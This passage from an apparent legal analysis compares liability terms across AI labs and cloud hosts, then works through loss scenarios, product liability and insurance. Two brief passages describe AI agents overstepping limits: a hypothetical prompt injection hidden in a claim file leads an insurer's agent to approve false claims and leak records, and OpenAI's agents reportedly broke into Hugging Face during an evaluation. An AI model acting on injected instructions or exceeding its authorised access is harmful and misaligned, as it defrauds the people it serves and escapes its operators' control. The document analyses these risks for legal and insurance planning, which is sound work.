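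Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which also govern Claude Platform on AWS, have the same main liability clauses as its Bedrock terms. The table compares these clauses with those in the customer agreement that AWS (2026) updated in June and in OpenAI's terms for its own services. The OpenAI column draws on OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) and ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, a third-party summary of OpenAI's current agreement. For what the customer must cover, it uses OpenAI's older *Business Terms*. The licence for OpenAI's models on Bedrock may differ.

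| | Anthropic, including on Bedrock | AWS | OpenAI, own services |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Usage rules** | Anthropic's usage policy and list of supported countries | AWS's acceptable-use and responsible-AI policies | OpenAI's usage policies |
| **What the company covers if an outsider sues the customer** | Intellectual property claims over the model, its training data or its outputs | Intellectual property claims over AWS's services, and over outputs of listed Amazon AI products | Intellectual property claims over the service or its outputs |
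| **What the customer covers if an outsider sues the company** | Claims over the customer's inputs or its prohibited uses | Claims over any use of the services, including all activity on the account | Claims over inputs, prohibited uses or the customer's applications |
| **Liability cap** | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Payments over 12 months for the service at fault | Payments over the previous 12 months |
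| **Excluded losses** | Consequential losses, lost profits, revenue, goodwill and data | Consequential losses, lost profits and customers, the value of content, and outages | Indirect and consequential losses, including lost profits |

Anthropic and AWS put their detailed data-processing duties in separate addenda that their main terms incorporate. Anthropic attaches its addendum to the Bedrock terms too, even though AWS handles the prompts there. European law requires processors to tell customers about breaches of personal data. Anthropic's terms also require customers to tell Anthropic promptly if they believe someone has broken into their account.

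The indemnities from labs and hosts cover intellectual property claims. If an author sues the insurer because Claude reproduced a passage from a novel, Anthropic will generally defend the case and pay any judgment, without a cap. AWS's indemnity for AI outputs wouldn't help, because it covers Amazon's own products, such as Nova and Amazon Q. Microsoft offers a similar copyright indemnity for the OpenAI models it sells, if customers use certain safeguards. None of these indemnities applies if the claims assistant leaks a medical record or gives a policyholder dangerous advice.

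Anthropic doesn't cover claims that arise from combining its service with technology "not provided by Anthropic". On Bedrock, AWS provides almost everything around the model, so a cautious buyer would ask for confirmation that using Bedrock doesn't trigger this exception. OpenAI's equivalent exception doesn't apply to products provided "by or on behalf of OpenAI", which suits sales through a host better. OpenAI also doesn't cover customers who disabled or ignored its safety features.

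The customer's promise to AWS is much broader than its promise to Anthropic. The customer must cover AWS's losses from outsiders' claims about the customer's use of the services, even if the customer followed every rule. The clause has no express exception for cases where AWS was at fault, although courts often read such clauses narrowly. The liability cap also doesn't apply to these losses. If policyholders sued AWS for $5 million over the insurer's chatbot, AWS could ask the insurer for the whole amount, while the insurer's own claim against AWS would be capped at a year's payments to AWS.

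Smaller labs' terms on Bedrock vary widely. Mistral caps its liability at four months' payments or €10,000, whichever is lower, so a customer that spends $2 million a year could recover only €10,000. Stability AI caps its liability at the higher of $10,000 and 12 months' payments. Cohere's terms fit a host-operated service better than Anthropic's do, because they state that the host runs the model and that Cohere generally doesn't receive the customer's data. They also exclude Cohere's liability for what the host does with that data.

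### A $30 million loss

Suppose the insurer spends $2 million a year on Claude through Bedrock. A fraudster hides instructions in a claim file, and they get past the safeguards. The insurer's AI agent approves false claims and emails policyholders' records to the fraudster. The total loss is $30 million.

| Loss | Amount | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| False claims paid | $8 million | Possibly direct, but the companies would dispute it |
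| Investigation, repairs and notices | $6 million | Probably direct, at least in part |
| Settlements with policyholders | $6 million | Disputed; no indemnity applies |
| Lost business | $10 million | Excluded by both Anthropic and AWS |

The insurer first has to show that Anthropic or AWS did something wrong, which may be the hardest part. Both provide their services "as is". Anthropic makes the customer responsible for checking whether outputs suit their purpose. AWS promises reasonable measures to help customers secure their content, but its May terms state only that Bedrock "may use" automated abuse detection. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded wording from around AWS's September revision that says AWS "may review" inputs and outputs after detecting a possible violation. These terms allow detection and review but don't require them, so a customer would struggle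 to show that AWS broke its contract by not doing either.

The insurer could also sue for negligence, but the liability limits would still apply. Anthropic's expressly cover negligence, and AWS's cover any legal theory. The cap makes most of the argument about direct and consequential losses irrelevant, because Anthropic would owe at most $2 million even if a tribunal accepted $20 million of the loss as recoverable.

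AWS's liability cap is harder to calculate because it depends on what the customer paid AWS for the service at fault. The insurer pays for Claude through an AWS invoice, but Anthropic is the seller and AWS classes the model as "Third-Party Content". AWS could therefore argue that those charges don't count towards its cap, which would then be very small if the insurer bought nothing else on Bedrock.

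| Outcome | Anthropic pays | AWS pays | Insurer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither company is liable** | $0 | $0 | $30 million |
| **Only Anthropic is liable** | $2 million | $0 | $28 million |
| **Both are liable, and Claude charges count towards AWS's cap** | $2 million | $2 million | $26 million |
| **Both are liable, but Claude charges don't count towards AWS's cap** | $2 million | Little or nothing | About $28 million |

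The insurer therefore bears at least 87% of the loss. A new customer would do worse, because after three months at the same rate its cap would be only the $500,000 it had paid.

The law can override these limits in extreme cases. California law governs Anthropic's contracts with most customers outside Europe, and it doesn't let a company limit its liability for wilful injury. OpenAI's older terms went further by removing the cap for gross negligence. They also let customers claim indirect losses, within the cap, if OpenAI had failed in its security duties. The current agreement has exceptions to the cap too, according to ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap*. If a customer lost 15 times its annual spending, an exception could let it recover far more than the cap allows.

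Large customers often negotiate better terms than these standard ones. A common compromise is a higher cap for particular failures, such as data breaches. If the insurer and Anthropic had agreed to a cap of five times the insurer's annual fees, the insurer could have recovered up to $10 million. The insurer would also want the contract to name the safeguards that someone must keep running, because a higher cap is of little use if no one has breached the contract.

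### Bills from stolen credentials

A customer whose keys are stolen usually owes the bill. AWS holds customers responsible for all activity on their accounts, authorised or not, unless AWS's breach of the agreement caused it. Anthropic's terms also make customers responsible for all activity on their accounts and the resulting fees. Sysdig calculated a worst case of $46,000 a day, which would come to $460,000 if a theft went unnoticed for ten days.

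AWS may choose not to bill for charges incurred after it suspends an account, but the contract doesn't oblige it to cancel earlier charges. When a lab sells the model, a refund may also depend on how the lab and the host share the revenue. OpenAI's listing for GPT-5.6 Terra doesn't offer refunds.

Worse, the customer's promise to cover AWS against outsiders' claims extends to "any activities under your AWS account". If the thief used the insurer's account to attack a hospital and the hospital sued AWS, AWS could try to pass the claim to the insurer, even though the insurer was also a victim.

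The case for charging the customer for unauthorised use is that only the customer can stop its staff from publishing a key on a website. But AWS can detect a sudden jump in spending, and it has less reason to act quickly if the customer will pay anyway. US law generally limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised charges to $50, which gives banks a strong reason to detect fraud. Cloud companies could adopt a milder version by charging the customer up to a spending limit the customer had set in advance and absorbing the rest.

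### People who signed nothing

Someone who loses $80,000 to a phishing email written with Claude has no contract with Anthropic or AWS, so the liability caps don't apply to them. To win a negligence case, they would have to work out which company to sue and show that it owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and caused the loss as a result.

Even then, US courts are often reluctant to make a party compensate a stranger for purely financial losses, or to hold it liable for someone else's deliberate crime. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court held that social media companies hadn't aided a terrorist attack merely by offering the attackers' organisation the same services as everyone else and failing to remove the group. The case concerned an anti-terrorism law, not negligence, but a host would probably cite it.

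A host that had specific warnings would be in a weaker position. If AWS's classifiers had flagged an account 40 times for fraud and AWS had left it open, a victim could argue that the next fraud was foreseeable. This gives hosts a reason not to look for misuse, since what they find can later be used against them. Courts could weaken that incentive by treating a failure to look as unreasonable too, at least for models whose misuse could do serious damage.

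California's suit against OpenAI shows how a state may describe a lab's duty to the public. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The Los Angeles Times reports that the state sued on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations.

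The suit concerns OpenAI's own agents, not a model served through a host, so the state doesn't have to work out which of several companies should have stopped them. If a customer's agent had done the same thing through Bedrock, OpenAI could have argued that AWS operated the monitoring, and AWS could have argued that OpenAI designed the model. A court could still apply a test based on foreseeable harm and missing safeguards to both companies, but it would need to know which safeguards each one controlled.

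### Is the host a manufacturer, a component supplier or a carrier?

Product liability can be easier to prove than negligence. In the European Union, an injured person must show that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software as a product, including software used through the cloud. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 came out a month before that date, so it may fall under the older rules unless Anthropic later changes it substantially.

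The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. Companies can't use contracts to limit this liability. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and may presume that a product was defective if the company refuses. This could help someone injured by a model who can't see the host's logs. However, the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses or compensate companies, so it wouldn't help the phishing victim or cover the insurer's $30 million loss.

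Which company would answer for a defective model depends partly on how a court classified the host.

A company that markets a product under its own name can count as its manufacturer even if someone else made it. "Manufacturer" is the weakest description of AWS's role, because AWS sells Claude as Anthropic's model. It fits Microsoft a little better, since Microsoft sells OpenAI's models under its own terms as part of Azure. A host could also become a manufacturer by substantially modifying a model outside the lab's control, for example by retraining it.

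A cloud host could be liable as a component supplier, because the directive counts some digital services as components if the product couldn't perform one of its functions without them. Claude on Bedrock can't answer anything unless AWS runs it, and AWS operates the classifiers that should block dangerous requests. The maker of a component is liable only if the manufacturer included it or allowed someone else to, and Anthropic agreed to this arrangement. AWS's best defence is that it supplies general computing services and that the defect was in the weights. That defence would be strong against a claim about how Anthropic trained the model, but weak if AWS had failed to install a classifier update.

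A host could argue that it is a carrier that merely transmits prompts and answers. A telephone company isn't liable for what callers say, and the directive's recitals exclude internet access from the services that count as components. The argument is convincing when Microsoft supplies the hardware for Claude in Foundry and Anthropic runs the service. It is much less convincing on Bedrock, where AWS processes the prompts, screens them and can refuse to answer.

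A host that runs the model therefore looks most like a component supplier, while one that only supplies machines looks most like a carrier. A US case gives some support to the first comparison. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother's claims over her son's death proceed against Character Technologies, which made the chatbot he had used, and against Google. She alleged that Google was a component manufacturer because it had taken a substantial part in integrating its models into the chatbot. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any trial. Google was also accused of much closer involvement than renting out computers, so the ruling is of little help in predicting how courts would treat an ordinary cloud contract.

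### Does the risk fall on whoever can prevent the harm?

The published terms assign the risk of some failures, but not others, to the party that can avoid them at the lowest cost. Lawyers and economists often defend contracts like these by arguing that they assign every risk this way.

| Failure | Who can best prevent it | Who bears most of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The model's training data infringes copyright | Lab | Lab, with exceptions |
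| The customer gives an agent more access than it needs | Customer | Customer |
| A thief uses a customer's key | Customer, with help from the service's operator | Customer |
| The lab's classifier misses a well-known attack | Lab | Customer |
| The host is slow to install a classifier update | Host | Customer |
| A criminal customer defrauds the public | The service's operator | The victims, unless they win in court |

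The customer controls a great deal. The insurer decided to let an agent approve payments, and it could have required an employee to approve any claim over $10,000. It also knew how much money was at risk, while Anthropic and AWS knew only that it was a $2 million customer. OpenAI applies the same reasoning by making customers responsible for its agents' actions and for setting suitable limits on them.

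This argument fails when the customer can't inspect or repair the safeguard. The insurer can't tell whether AWS is running this week's classifier or last month's. The insurer can switch to another host, but it wouldn't know which one updates faster. The theory fits the last row of the table even less well, because a criminal's promise to cover AWS's losses is worthless if the account belongs to a shell company with no assets.

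The labs' best argument for low liability caps is that removing them could be expensive. If one customer in 1,000 lost $30 million each year, full compensation would cost an average of $30,000 per customer, or 1.5% of a $2 million bill. If one in 20 did, it would cost $1.5 million per customer, or 75% of the bill. Nobody has published the figures needed to tell which rate is closer to the real one. The copyright indemnities show that labs will accept uncapped liability for something they control when customers demand it, although copyright claims are easier to define than safety failures.

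### What insurers will cover

The insurer in the example could buy insurance of its own. A cyber policy might pay for the investigation, the notices to policyholders and some lost business. A professional liability policy might cover claims from policyholders who received bad advice. Neither would necessarily cover the false claims that the agent paid. Liability policies also often exclude obligations that a business took on only by contract, which could include the insurer's uncapped promise to AWS.

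Some insurers have also begun to exclude AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, made optional exclusions for generative AI available from January 2026. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from some policies. Other companies sell cover for AI risks. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 Armilla began selling cover, backed by Lloyd's of London insurers, for losses caused by AI tools that don't work as they should.

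Insurers can usually manage one large loss, but they have more trouble when a single fault causes thousands of losses at once. Selling the same model through three clouds makes that more likely. If one bad update cost 1,000 customers $30 million each, the losses would total $30 billion, while those customers would have paid only $2 billion a year for the model. Insurers that cover this risk will want to know how quickly a lab and its hosts can withdraw a faulty model, and they could charge less to customers whose hosts can prove they do this quickly.
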